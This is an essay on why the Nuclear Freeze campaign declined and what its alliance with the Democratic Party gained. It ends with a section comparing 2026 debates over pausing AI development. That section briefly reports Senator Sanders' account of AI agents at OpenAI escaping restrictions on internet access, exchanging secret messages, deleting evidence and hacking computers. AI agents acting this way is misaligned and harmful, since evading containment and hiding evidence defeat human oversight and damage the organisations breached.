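But the theory is hard to disprove, because almost any government reaction can count as absorbing dissent. It also fits the Freeze imperfectly. Reagan softened his language and proposed arms talks in the spring of 1982, and the campaign kept growing for the rest of the year. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks at the end of 1983, so the two governments were not negotiating during the 1984 election. The theory fits better from 1985, when talks resumed and Reagan met Gorbachev.

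Maar gives more of the blame to the politicians who weakened the resolution and to Reagan's missile defense programme. Maar added in a later book, *Freeze!* (2021), that Reagan's re-election did the campaign "irreparable damage." Cortright agrees that Reagan took over part of the movement's message but sees this as evidence of the movement's influence. He quotes Kehler's remark that the man who won in 1984 was "quite different from the Ronald Reagan of 1980."

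Several insiders thought the campaign had hurt itself by going to Washington too soon. Its original strategy document contained a warning that a premature move into national politics would do more harm than good, according to Cortright, who cites *From Protest to Policy* (1988) by Pam Solo, one of the campaign's leaders. The organisers were unprepared when Congress took up the freeze in 1982, and over the following 15 months the resolution grew from 16 lines to 152.

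Cortright doubts that the movement could have avoided the alliance. Once members of Congress had sponsored a freeze, the movement could hardly let them speak for it unsupervised, and it could not ignore a primary in which nearly every candidate endorsed its demand. His argument is a strong reply to the charge that the campaign should have stayed away from Washington, but a weaker defense of building an electoral operation around a presidential race that the Democrats were likely to lose.

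Forsberg, who had been president of Freeze Voter, came to agree with the harshest version of the criticism. She told Cevoli that the Democratic Party had co-opted the movement by "giving the idea lip service." She also said, wrongly, that Mondale had not offered to stop anything. He had opposed the MX missile and promised to halt testing if Moscow did the same. Besides co-optation, she blamed the decline on activists' faith in a non-binding resolution, the progress of arms control in Reagan's second term and the usual splits in the peace movement.

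The loss of press attention might have been a separate cause of the decline. A campaign with no power over policy depends on publicity to recruit people and worry politicians. Meyer observes that new tactics attract coverage but the novelty wears off fairly quickly, and by 1983 the freeze campaign had already had its march, referendums and House vote. The writer Jonathan Schell told Cevoli that people throughout the nuclear age had become worried and then forgotten about it as soon as they could. But editors may also have dropped the story because less was happening, in which case the movement's decline was partly responsible for the fall in coverage.

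### Did coverage and money fall before the party embrace?

If the Democrats started the movement's decline by taking over its demand, media coverage and funding should have fallen only afterwards. If they fell earlier, something else must have started the decline, although the Democrats could still have made it worse.

Whether the alliance caused the movement's decline depends partly on when the alliance began. Kennedy sponsored a freeze resolution in March 1982, nearly all the Democratic presidential candidates had endorsed a freeze by October 1983, and the party adopted its platform in July 1984.

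| Period | The Democrats | The movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Kennedy sponsors the resolution with the Republican Hatfield | Holds its largest march; wins in nine of ten states |
| 1983 | House leaders pass a weakened resolution; most candidates endorse a freeze | Raises $610,000 from walks; press attention drops after the end of the year |
| 1984 | The party adopts a freeze in its platform and loses the presidency | Freeze Voter raises most of its money; SANE has 100,000 members |
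| 1985 to 1986 | The party is out of the White House but wins back the Senate in 1986 | Collects a million signatures; begins mass civil disobedience in Nevada |
| 1987 to 1988 | The party chooses a new presidential candidate | The Freeze merges with SANE; 60,000 march in New York |

The campaign grew for at least eight months after Kennedy's resolution, so if the party's embrace began then, absorption seems to have been harmless at first. If the embrace began with the platform, it came too late to have started the decline. *Calling to Halt*, Macmillan's history of the campaign, dates the start of the decline to the end of 1982, when the movement failed to turn its popularity into policy. The press had also turned to other subjects before the convention.

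The dates fit the absorption theory best if the party's embrace began with the candidates' endorsements in late 1983, just before coverage fell. But it is not obvious why those endorsements would have made reporters lose interest. A presidential primary usually brings an issue more coverage, and Langille thought this one had increased coverage of nuclear weapons.

Funding, by contrast, rose while the Democratic Party was adopting the freeze and lost its purpose when the party was defeated in 1984. The party's absorption of the movement could therefore have contributed to the campaign's later financial trouble. The campaign had asked its supporters to give money and weekends to an election, and it had nothing as exciting for them to do the following January.

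### Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands

In 1979 NATO agreed to place new missiles in five European countries if talks with Moscow failed. The London School of Economics describes similar waves of protest in all five. Because the countries' parties and timetables differed, comparing them is a way to separate the effects of party allies from those of other events. If party support weakens a movement, the movements with the closest allies should have declined soonest. If the missiles mattered more, each movement should have declined when its own government decided whether to accept them, whoever its allies were.

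The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) in Britain had a closer ally than the Freeze ever had. The Labour Party fought the June 1983 election on a promise to get rid of Britain's nuclear weapons and refuse the American ones, and won its smallest share of the vote since 1918. CND did not collapse after the election. On 22 October, hundreds of thousands of people came to its demonstration in London's Hyde Park, which LSE's collection of CND leaflets records as part of a week of protests around the world. Cruise missiles arrived at the Greenham Common air base the following month, and CND did not draw as large a crowd again that decade.

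CND's membership went on rising, however. According to Plonka, of the University of Warwick, it peaked at nearly 100,000 in 1985, two years after Labour's defeat. CND's trade union section was also moving closer to Labour. The section's report for 1985, held by The Sparrows' Nest, an archive in Nottingham, mentions several meetings with Labour's spokespeople and a plan to link disarmament to the party's campaign for jobs. According to another of the section's documents in the same archive, 28 national unions were affiliated to CND. A British movement could evidently survive a disastrous defeat for its party, at least for a time, although membership figures may overstate activity because people can keep paying subscriptions long after they stop marching.

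West Germany is harder to interpret because the Social Democrats backed the movement so close to the missiles' arrival that the effects of the two can't be separated. Helmut Schmidt, the Social Democratic chancellor, had supported NATO's plan, so the movement developed in opposition to the main party of the left. The Social Democrats lost power in October 1982 and turned against the missiles at a special conference in November 1983. Parliament approved the deployment three days after the conference ended. About a million people had protested across the country that October, and the movement never matched that again.

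Peace activists had also helped to build the Greens, a new party that entered parliament in March 1983. The party gave them a lasting place in politics but did not sustain the mass protests. Cortright met the Greens at a conference in 1987, after the superpowers had agreed to remove the missiles. He found them "unexpectedly glum," because many thought they had failed by not stopping the deployment in 1983.

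The Netherlands is the most useful case because its government put off its decision on deploying the missiles. A council of churches led the Dutch movement, and the Labour Party opposed the missiles from early on. About 550,000 people demonstrated in The Hague in October 1983. In 1985, while the movements in neighbouring countries were shrinking, Dutch activists collected about 3.7 million signatures, a quarter of the population. The government approved the deployment that November, and the movement declined soon afterwards. The movement had the same party ally throughout, so the alliance cannot explain why the decline came in late 1985 rather than two years earlier.

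The comparison suggests that the missiles explain the movement's decline better than the parties do. But the main party of the left eventually sided with the movement in all three countries, so the comparison cannot show what happens to a movement with no large ally.

The new missiles were also going to Europe, so Americans never faced a deployment decision like the Dutch one. The closest equivalent was the 1984 election, which settled who would control nuclear policy for the next four years. Reagan's re-election would have discouraged the Freeze campaign even if it had endorsed nobody, but the campaign probably made the result more discouraging by making his defeat its main goal for the year.

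### Antiwar protesters after the Democrats won

The best evidence that a party can cause a movement to lose its participants comes from the protests against the Iraq War. Political scientist Michael Heaney and sociologist Fabio Rojas surveyed 5,398 demonstrators at 27 protests between January 2007 and December 2009 to learn why the crowds disappeared while American troops were still fighting. They published the results in *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011). If party loyalty was a cause, Democrats should have left faster than other protesters once their party held power.

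After the Democrats won control of Congress in November 2006, some of the antiwar movement's largest groups began to focus on lobbying. Democrats made up 37 percent of the protesters in January 2009, when Barack Obama took office, but only 19 percent that November, although Obama was sending more troops to Afghanistan. Heaney and Rojas concluded that many Democrats had marched mainly because they opposed a Republican president. They developed the argument in their book *Party in the Street* (2015).

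Party loyalty cannot directly explain the whole collapse. If only Democrats had stayed away during 2009, the fall in their share of the crowds from 37 to 19 percent would have made the crowds about 22 percent smaller. But the largest rallies had shrunk from tens of thousands of people or more in early 2007 to thousands or hundreds in 2009, so many people who were not Democrats must have left as well. Heaney and Rojas explain this by arguing that the groups organising the protests lost money and allies when Democrats withdrew, and could no longer bring out everyone else.

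Cortright, who helped found an antiwar coalition called Win Without War, objects to describing this as a collapse. He argues that activists moved from marching to lobbying and elections because those now offered a better chance of ending the war. One researcher estimates that MoveOn, an online network close to the Democratic Party, channelled almost $100 million and a million volunteers to Obama's campaign. The last American troops left Iraq in December 2011, though Cortright acknowledges that Obama was following a timetable the Bush administration had agreed with the Iraqi government. The change of tactics also left few people marching against the war in Afghanistan.

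The Freeze declined under the opposite conditions, with Reagan still president after the Democrats lost in 1984. On Heaney and Rojas's theory, Democrats who disliked Reagan had good reason to keep protesting. The theory would predict a fall in protest after November 1986, when the Democrats won back the Senate. That is close to Cortright's date for the peak in membership, but Reagan and Gorbachev were then moving towards a treaty, which would have calmed people of any party. The surveys show that a party's victory can shrink a movement, but they offer no evidence that a defeat can do the same.

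### Party platforms and protest coverage

Heaney's 2024 study covers nuclear weapons directly and over a much longer period. He collected every paragraph about them in the Democratic and Republican platforms from 1944 to 2020, about 4 percent of each party's text. He labelled each passage as pro-nuclear, anti-nuclear or neutral, then calculated scores by subtracting the number of anti-nuclear labels from the number of pro-nuclear ones. He compared these scores with his count of articles in *The New York Times*.

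Heaney found that a more anti-nuclear Democratic platform was followed by more coverage of protest the next year, the opposite of what we would expect if absorption usually quiets protest. Each additional point in the anti-nuclear direction was associated with about two and a half more points of protest coverage, after he controlled for the Republican platform, the president's party and a measure of nuclear danger. Coverage was also higher after pro-nuclear Republican platforms and under Republican presidents.

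He reports one result that seems to support absorption, writing that protest is lower when the parties are further apart, but this does not match his table. When one party is pro-nuclear and the other anti-nuclear, the product of their scores is negative. The coefficient on that product is also negative, so the model associates a wide gap between the parties with more protest coverage.

This evidence does not prove that a friendly platform helps a movement. The analysis of later coverage has only 19 observations, so a single unusual election such as 1984 could strongly affect the result. Heaney did all the labelling himself, and no one else had yet checked it. He also warns that protest may shape platforms while platforms shape protest. The study is still useful evidence against a general rule that movements fall silent once a party agrees with them.

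It also suggests that the alliance hurt the movement in a more specific way. The Democrats were more anti-nuclear in 1984 than they had ever been, but after Mondale's defeat they seem to have left the subject to the Republicans for the rest of the 1980s and 1990s. The Republicans had written more in favor of arms control in 1984 than in any other year. The Freeze lost much of its place in the Democratic platform just as its opponents were learning to talk about arms control.

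### Movements that lasted inside a party

Some movements have joined a party and become more powerful. The political scientist Daniel Schlozman compared five movements in *When Movements Anchor Parties* (2015). Organized labor gained lasting influence over the Democrats from the 1930s, and the Christian Right did the same with the Republicans from the 1970s. The abolitionists after the Civil War, the Populists of the 1890s and the movement against the Vietnam War did not gain the same lasting influence.

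Schlozman argues that party leaders accept such an alliance when a movement can provide votes, money and networks that the party cannot easily get elsewhere, and when the rest of the party's coalition will tolerate what the movement wants in return. Unions had dues-paying members in the industrial states and could get them to the polls every two years. Conservative Christian groups could reach millions of voters through churches. Both also had to accept partial victories, but their parties could not drop them without losing elections.

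The Freeze had much less to bargain with. Its 20,000 volunteers and $3.5 million were impressive for a new organization, but the Democrats could replace them. Most of its supporters did not base their vote on the issue, and about half of Reagan's voters favored a freeze. Daniel Ellsberg, the former defense official who leaked the Pentagon Papers, told Cevoli that Reagan's landslide could only mean that the arms race was "a rather low priority in people's minds." The party lost little by turning to other issues after 1984, because few freeze supporters would punish it.

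The Freeze also had a demand that a government could meet, or appear to meet, in a few years. Workers have wages to defend under every president, but most people worry about nuclear war only when it seems likely. Cortright told Cevoli that success leads people to "go back to their normal lives." Such a movement struggles to maintain the permanent organisation that gave labor its influence.

### How much absorption explains

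The Freeze's absorption into the Democratic Party probably explains little of why it stopped growing. By the end of 1982, the campaign had held its largest march and won most of its referendums. It had no obvious next step that was equally popular and could stop a weapon. The press was losing interest by the time the Democrats adopted their platform. From 1985, renewed talks between Washington and Moscow gave worried people a reason to leave the problem to their governments, as Meyer's theory predicts.

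Absorption can explain more of what happened after November 1984. The campaign had put its money and many of its most experienced people into an election it was likely to lose, and it had planned its work around the election calendar. When Mondale lost, it had to find new work for its volunteers while its ally in Washington was turning to other issues. If the campaign had kept more of its resources in local groups, it would probably still have been smaller in 1987 than in 1982, but it might have declined more gradually.

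The party never absorbed the whole movement, either. Most local groups were not part of Freeze Voter, and the activists who collected a million signatures or walked onto the Nevada Test Site acted without instructions from the Democrats. Absorption contributed to the decline, but probably less than Reagan's change of course and the low priority voters gave the freeze.

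## What the alliance with Democrats gained in policy

Congress never adopted a freeze, but between 1985 and 1992 it limited MX missiles to 50, banned tests of an anti-satellite weapon and set a date to end American nuclear testing. These measures were legally binding, unlike the 1983 freeze resolution.

Protest could worry a president enough that he changed policy without a vote in Congress. Allies in Congress could refuse to fund a weapon even if the president wanted it, but they often had their own reasons for doing so, such as the budget deficit. So a law that Democrats voted for did not necessarily result from their alliance with the Freeze. The case for crediting the alliance is stronger if activists helped elect the law's sponsor or had already asked for the same measure.

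### The MX missile

The Carter administration planned to build 200 MX missiles and shuttle them among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Utah and Nevada. Cortright, whose organisation SANE fought the plan, describes a coalition against it of ranchers, Native American communities, environmentalists and taxpayer groups. In May 1981 the Mormon church also came out against the plan.

In October 1981 Reagan dropped the MX shelters and halved the number of missiles from 200 to 100. The Reagan Library has published both his secret directive, which ordered enough for "100 operational missiles," and his public announcement (1981), in which he argued that the Soviet Union could build missiles faster than the United States could build shelters. Cortright counts the reduction from 200 missiles to 50 as a success for the campaign against the MX. Local opposition probably made the shelters easier to abandon,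 but Reagan made the first cut himself, five months before Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their freeze resolution.

Congress made the second cut, from 100 MX missiles to 50. SANE, the Council for a Livable World and the citizens' lobby Common Cause worked with House leaders on amendments to the annual defense bills. Their lobbyists met every Monday in Washington and kept in touch with activists in members' districts, who pressured their representatives. The groups lost several close votes. In May 1984 the House voted 218 to 212 against removing money for buying the missile, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 631*. Early in 1985 it approved 21 more by 217 to 210. The Los Angeles Times article *House Gives Final Approval for 21 More MXs, 217 to 210* reported that 187 Democrats voted against the missiles and 61 voted for them. If four of those 61 had switched, the House would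 have rejected the missiles.

The deadlock ended on 23 May 1985, when the Republican-controlled Senate voted 78 to 20 to stop at 50 missiles unless the administration found a better way to base them. Sam Nunn, a hawkish Georgia Democrat, sponsored the amendment. In the House, even the Republican alternative would have halted the missile at 50, at least temporarily, and members voted 233 to 184 that 40 were enough, according to Voteview's *99th Congress > House > Vote 152*. The two chambers settled on 50. By September, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had "no problem" with that number, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985).

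The peace movement alone does not explain a vote of 78 to 20. In the Los Angeles Times' *Did Senate Vote Deal Fatal Blow to Future of MX?*, an Air Force officer said that voters were pressing normally friendly members of Congress about the budget deficit. Nobody had found a safe place for the missile, though Les Aspin, the Wisconsin Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, had counted 34 proposals, including one to hide it in fake beer trucks. An independent analyst said that replacing older missiles with 50 MXs would add only 350 warheads to an arsenal of more than 10,000.

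The lobbying still mattered because it delayed the programme long enough for these problems to affect it. Pentagon officials later complained in the State Department's *Talking Points Prepared in the Office of the Secretary of Defense* that Congress had been acting "to slow and divert this plan" since 1982. Freeze supporters provided some of the pressure in members' districts. Freeze Voter contributed much less to the result, since its four Senate winners of 1984 could not have changed the outcome in May 1985.

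The missile also gave moderates in Congress something to bargain with. After the administration lost a vote on the MX in late 1982, a group including Representative Al Gore (D-Tennessee) and Senator William Cohen (R-Maine) offered to support the missile if Reagan negotiated more seriously. Disarmament groups rejected the deal, but by late 1983 the administration had accepted a more flexible position in the START talks. A 1983 paper put online by the Reagan Library (2024) attributes much of this progress to compromise between Congress and the White House. It credits the Scowcroft Commission, Reagan's advisory panel on strategic weapons, with encouraging that compromise.

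Cortright sees the new position as an indirect result of grassroots pressure. This is reasonable, because without strong opposition to the MX the moderates would have had nothing to bargain with. But the members who won the concession were willing to vote for the missile, and Freeze Voter tried to unseat Cohen the following year. Cortright also acknowledges that the negotiations stayed largely deadlocked until Gorbachev took power.

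### Anti-satellite weapons

The Air Force was developing a small missile that an F-15 fighter could launch at a satellite. In December 1983, Freeze delegates asked Congress to stop funding tests of such weapons as long as the Soviet Union also refrained from testing. George Brown, a California Democrat, got the House to pass similar limits as amendments to defense bills.

In 1984 the Senate agreed only to a ban until March 1985, after which the Air Force could carry out up to three tests. Brown tried again in June 1985 and won the House vote by 229 to 193 (Los Angeles Times, 1985), but the Senate had already rejected a ban by 51 to 35 (Los Angeles Times, *Senate Backs Final Tests of Anti-Satellite Weapon*). Before the Air Force could test its anti-satellite weapon against an object in space, Reagan also had to certify that he was trying in good faith to negotiate limits with Moscow. He did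 so on 20 August (Reagan Library, 1985).

In its spending bill for 1986, Congress went further and banned tests against objects in space. Peace Magazine called the result "in effect, an ASAT [anti-satellite] freeze" because the Soviet Union was observing its own moratorium. To get around the ban, the Air Force considered aiming the weapon at the heat of a star.

The ban lasted about three years. By May 1988 the administration had given up the programme, and the House voted 205 to 197 against making the ban permanent. One Republican congressman told the Los Angeles Times, in *House Rejects Banning ASAT Tests in Space*, that the Pentagon had cancelled the weapon partly because of opposition in Congress and partly because of its many development problems.

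There is good evidence that allies in Congress stopped these tests, but it is less clear that the Freeze persuaded them to. Brown's measure was close to what the campaign wanted, but the idea was common among arms control experts, and he may well have proposed it without the campaign.

### The House votes of 1986

In August 1986 the House attached more arms control measures to a defense bill than it ever had before. A reporter for *Congressional Quarterly* called the series of votes a "grand slam." Members voted to:

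- suspend nuclear tests above one kiloton, if the Soviet Union did the same and both accepted monitoring;
- stop the president from deploying weapons beyond the limits in SALT II;
- renew the ban on anti-satellite tests;
- delay the production of new chemical weapons;
- hold spending on missile defense at $3.1 billion, when Reagan had asked for $5.3 billion.

The testing measure passed by 234 to 155. Cortright attributes it to Markey, who had also sponsored the freeze resolution. But LCV's *Nuclear Test Ban*, an environmental group's voting guide, lists Aspin and two other Democrats as the sponsors. Markey developed the idea, and Aspin's sponsorship probably won it more votes.

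Aspin had angered liberal Democrats by supporting the MX and military aid to rebels in Nicaragua, and there were rumours that they would try to remove him as committee chairman. The Los Angeles Times article *House Votes Defense Bill Loaded With Arms Curbs* reported that he pushed the arms control measures partly to win them back. This is some of the best evidence that having allies inside the party mattered, because liberal Democrats could threaten a chairman's job and activists outside Congress could not.

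Cortright links the votes to the movement's growing membership, which he says peaked that year. The election of Freeze Voter's candidates was less important. Even if all 25 of its 1984 House winners voted for the testing measure, it would still have passed by 209 to 180 had they all voted against it. The chemical weapons measure was much closer, at 210 to 209, but it had little to do with a nuclear freeze and its sponsor was a Republican, John Porter of Illinois, as Voteview's *Key Vote 99th Congress > House > Vote 750* shows.

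In the House, 145 Republicans voted against the bill, up from 64 against the previous year's. They tried to send it back to committee to strip out four of the arms control measures but lost by 247 to 163, according to Voteview's *99th Congress > House > Vote 766*. The Republican Senate had passed its own version without these limits, so the two chambers had to agree on a text.

In October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik, House Democrats dropped most of their demands because they feared Reagan would blame them if the summit failed. The Los Angeles Times article *The Reykjavik Summit* reported that the final terms left out the binding limits on SALT II and nuclear testing and gave missile defense about $3.5 billion. In return, Reagan promised to submit two older nuclear testing treaties to the Senate. The anti-satellite ban survived. Norman Dicks, the Washington Democrat behind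 the SALT II measure, said that "without a summit, we might have won."

The House votes of 1986 produced much less law than the term "grand slam" suggests. They may have encouraged the White House to negotiate, as Cortright argues, although Reagan was already preparing for the summit. The episode also showed that the movement could rely on House Democrats to support arms control when they could accuse Reagan of obstructing it, but that they were reluctant to fight him while he was talking to Gorbachev.

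### The end of nuclear testing

The House voted to restrict nuclear tests again in 1987 and 1988, and each time the Senate refused. Mike Kopetski, who sponsored the restriction that eventually became law, owed his seat partly to Freeze activists. Organisers from Oregon Peaceworks persuaded Kopetski, then a Democratic state legislator, to run for Congress and promised to work for him. They also asked him to join the protests at the Nevada Test Site, and he came back convinced that testing should stop. He narrowly lost in 1988 and won in 1990. Cortright heard this account from one of the organisers, who may have exaggerated the group's importance, but it connects the movement to a law more directly than anything in the history of the MX.

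Kopetski proposed a one-year moratorium in autumn 1991 and recruited Richard Gephardt, a leading House Democrat, as a cosponsor. SANE/FREEZE and religious groups organised pressure on members. The House approved the moratorium in June 1992 by 237 to 167, according to the environmental group LCV.

By then the Cold War was over, and the case for testing had weakened. Gorbachev had announced another year-long halt in October 1991, and Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, continued it and asked the United States to join. *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019) treats the American bill as a response to these moves. The legislation might have failed without them, but Congress had not followed when the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1985.

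Mark Hatfield led the effort in the Senate with George Mitchell, the Democratic majority leader. They brought in James Exon, a hawkish Nebraska Democrat who chaired the subcommittee on nuclear forces. Their opponents made a serious case that safety required more tests. In the debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act* (1992), J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana listed 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons. Many of the remaining warheads lacked modern protection against fire or accidental explosion, and weapons scientists said they needed tests to add it.

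The sponsors' compromise amendment banned all tests until July 1993, then allowed up to 15 before October 1996, mainly to check new safety features. After that, underground testing would end unless one of the former Soviet republics tested again, according to LCV's *Nuclear Testing Ban*. The president also had to plan for a worldwide ban by the same date. On 3 August the Senate voted 68 to 26 in favor.

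President George H. W. Bush threatened to veto the measure, but its sponsors had attached it to an energy and water funding bill that also contained $500 million for a particle accelerator in Texas, his home state. Cortright (2025), in *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban*, says the measure had enough support to override a veto. But the June vote in the House fell short of the necessary two thirds, so the choice of bill probably mattered a good deal. Bush signed the bill on 2 October.

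President Bill Clinton extended the moratorium in 1993, and the 15 permitted tests never took place. His administration also helped negotiate the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The Senate rejected the treaty by 51 to 48, but the United States kept to its moratorium. In late 2025 President Trump said that testing would resume, but the energy secretary said that no nuclear explosions were planned "at this time." In September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration set off an underground explosion in Nevada, using only chemical explosives, to improve its ability to detect other countries' nuclear tests (NNSA 2026).

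The testing law is the strongest example of a policy gain won by Freeze activists and allies they had helped elect. But it was only partly a gain from joining the Democrats, since the national campaign to defeat Reagan did not contribute to it and the senator who led the fight was a Republican who had first proposed a freeze in 1979.

### Did the movement change Reagan's policy?

In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated the missiles that millions of Europeans had protested against. The 1991 START treaty reduced long-range weapons. Some historians consider these agreements the movement's greatest success, even though neither was a freeze.

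Wittner makes the strongest version of this claim. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement that earlier presidents negotiated. In the autumn of 1983, as protests grew in the United States and Europe, he told Secretary of State Shultz that if "arms control remains an issue," he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Wittner also argues that the movement influenced the Soviet side. Gorbachev often met Western activists and said in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. In Wittner's account, both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons by the early 1990s, so the Freeze had achieved its aims.

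Cortright relies more on timing. Reagan softened his language, opened talks on long-range weapons and made his proposals more flexible before Gorbachev came to power, so Gorbachev cannot explain those changes. Cortright also points out that European marchers had demanded the removal of missiles on both sides, which the INF Treaty achieved.

The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf studied the effect of protest on American arms control in a 1998 book, *Domestic Society and International Cooperation*. Wittner took David Gergen's remark about the "dagger" from this book. The remark is good evidence that the White House took the movement seriously, but it does not show that the movement caused a treaty five years later.

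A rival explanation is that Reagan had always disliked nuclear weapons. His comment to Shultz supports both explanations. He mentioned arms control as a political issue, which suggests pressure, but voters were not demanding that he offer to abolish all nuclear weapons. Fear of losing an election also cannot explain why he discussed abolition with Gorbachev at Reykjavik in 1986, when he could not run for president again and the Freeze was shrinking.

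Others credit the military buildup. In an August 1986 radio address, Reagan said his missile defense programme had "helped bring the Soviets back to the negotiating table" (Reagan Library, 1986). He complained that the House was about to give away what his negotiators were trying to trade. The INF Treaty fits this argument fairly well. Reagan had offered the zero option four months before the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution, and Moscow refused. It accepted only after NATO had deployed missiles that the Freeze would have stopped.

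But Soviet leaders also faced the buildup from 1981 to 1985 without agreeing to Reagan's terms, and they walked out of the talks when the NATO missiles arrived. The Soviet leadership changed in March 1985, which is the best reason for giving Gorbachev most of the credit. He halted nuclear tests without an American promise to do the same, and accepted cuts that his predecessors had rejected. Other influences on him are hard to measure, but the buildup may have helped persuade him that the Soviet Union could not afford the arms race, and the peace movement may have helped persuade him that the West would not attack.

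Meyer warns against relying on officials' recollections to settle such questions, because politicians rarely admit that protesters changed their minds, especially about national security, and prefer to take the credit themselves. He suggests looking for policy changes that are hard to explain without a movement. Reagan's decision to open arms talks in 1982 fits that description reasonably well, because he had wanted to complete his buildup first. The INF Treaty does not, since Reagan's beliefs and a new Soviet leader could plausibly explain it without the Freeze.

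The movement probably helped bring Reagan to the negotiating table earlier than he had planned and gave him political reasons to stay there. It had much less control over what the two governments agreed to. Most of its influence came from protests, referendums and polls in 1982, before the Democratic Party put a freeze in its platform. Allies in Congress added to the pressure by threatening the MX missile program, but there is little evidence that the party's endorsement in 1984 brought the treaties closer.

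### Why the gains felt like defeats

Meyer argues that even the most influential movements usually get much less than they ask for. They are coalitions, so a compromise that satisfies some members looks like failure to others. Opponents of missile defense had this problem in 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited it. Some had opposed missile defense to preserve nuclear deterrence, while others were peace activists who hoped to end the arms race. The treaty was a victory for both groups, but the peace activists could hardly celebrate it because it left thousands of nuclear weapons in place.

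The Freeze's gains were similar. Organisers who had promised to stop the arms race could not easily ask volunteers to celebrate 50 new missiles with ten warheads each. Some successes were also hard to see, because they consisted of Congress declining to buy more missiles. Meyer thinks organisers should still claim such modest results as victories, because otherwise supporters conclude that their work was useless and the politicians who helped them get no reward.

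Howard Lisnoff, who canvassed for the freeze in Rhode Island, thinks it gained little in policy. Writing in CounterPunch, he compared the movement to a huge coffee morning and said it "made no demands on power." He recalled a worker at a nuclear submarine yard who happily signed the petition because it committed him to nothing.

Lisnoff's criticism of the petition is right, and it also applies to the referendums and the House resolution. But he is wrong that Reagan completely ignored the Freeze, since White House staff spent months organising against it. His criticism also fits the later campaigns poorly, because activists who blocked roads in Nevada or lobbied against MX funding were demanding that the government give something up. The movement won its clearest legal gains after it turned from a general appeal to specific funding votes.

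The table grades the evidence that the movement or its alliance with Democrats caused each result.

| Result | Main source of influence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Gains** | | |
| Reagan opens arms talks earlier, 1982 | Protest, with help from Congress | Well supported |
| MX cut from 200 to 100, 1981 | Local opposition in Utah and Nevada | Weak |
| MX cut from 100 to 50, 1985 | Allies in Congress and grassroots lobbying; also the deficit and the basing problem | Disputed |
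| Ban on anti-satellite tests, 1985 to 1988 | Allies in Congress | Well supported for the allies; weak for the Freeze |
| Law to end nuclear testing, 1992 | Activists and allies in both parties; also the Russian moratorium | Well supported |
| INF Treaty, 1987, and START, 1991 | Protest, if the movement had an effect | Disputed |
| **Costs** | | |
| A weaker freeze resolution, 1983 | Compromises to win votes in Congress | Well supported |
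| Money and staff committed to a lost election, 1984 | Alliance with Democrats | Well supported |
| Test ban and SALT II limits dropped, 1986 | Democrats' fear of blame before the summit | Well supported |
| Loss of moderate Republican partners | Freeze Voter's choice of candidates | Weak |
| Faster decline after 1984 | Dependence on the Democrats | Disputed |

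## Where the two parties stand on pausing AI in 2026

Nearly every Democrat who ran for president in 1984 supported a nuclear freeze. According to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, reporters asked nearly 20 Democrats who might run in 2028 whether they supported a halt to AI development, and none said yes. By early December 2026, an AI pause had a well-known sponsor in the Senate, but neither party had backed it. Democrats had given much more support to limits on data centers and government checks on the most powerful models. The Trump administration opposed slowing AI development, although most Republican voters thought it was moving too fast.

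### Three separate demands

In *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026), Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, called for an immediate pause in the development of advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. He defined superintelligence as an artificial mind smarter than any human and able to operate beyond human control.

A data-center moratorium would temporarily stop the construction of the large computing facilities that AI companies use. It would slow AI only indirectly, because companies could keep training models in existing facilities or build new ones abroad. Many of its supporters are more worried about electricity bills, water and house prices than about superintelligence.

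Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed a third approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants a law requiring the leading companies to assess the risks of their models, let outsiders test the models and allow evaluators to work inside their laboratories. The government could block training it considered too risky. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

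Amodei opposes a general pause. Under regulated pacing, companies would keep building stronger models, with checks and short delays between them. But a government with the power to block a training run could in effect pause one company, and regulated pacing could become quite restrictive if officials used that power often.

### Sanders and the possible candidates for 2028

Sanders first asked the companies to stop voluntarily. In August he wrote to Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, quoting their own safety pledges. *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building* (Stanciuc, 2026) summed up the message as a warning that the Senate would act if the companies did not stop.

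On 3 September he announced a bill after an incident at OpenAI alarmed him. More than 1,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had got around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. By his account, they exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, deleted evidence and hacked into another company's computers, then into OpenAI.

Sanders presents superintelligence as a danger to all of humanity. He wants the federal government to stop it at home and work to prevent it everywhere else through an international effort, but he did not make the American ban conditional on other countries accepting one. In that respect, his proposal is closer to the unilateral moratoria that Forsberg rejected than to a bilateral freeze.

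Sanders returned to the subject in a Senate speech on 1 December, calling AI a "national emergency." Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reported that Sanders had sponsored the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and hoped to pass legislation that would also pause advanced AI. The bill does not appear to have come to a vote, and he would have to reintroduce it after the current Congress ends in January.

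Other ambitious Democrats have been careful about the idea. About half of the possible candidates Axios contacted, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg, did not reply. Only one person directly answered the question about a halt. Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff declined to comment on it, and Ro Khanna, a California congressman, said instead that AI must follow the principles of the pope's encyclical on the subject.

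Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticising Sanders. "A pause is fine," he said, "but then what?" The question is fair, since a pause is only useful if somebody has a plan for the time gained. But Emanuel wanted to use the time to meet the country's energy needs, which addresses complaints about data centers and has little to do with losing control of AI.

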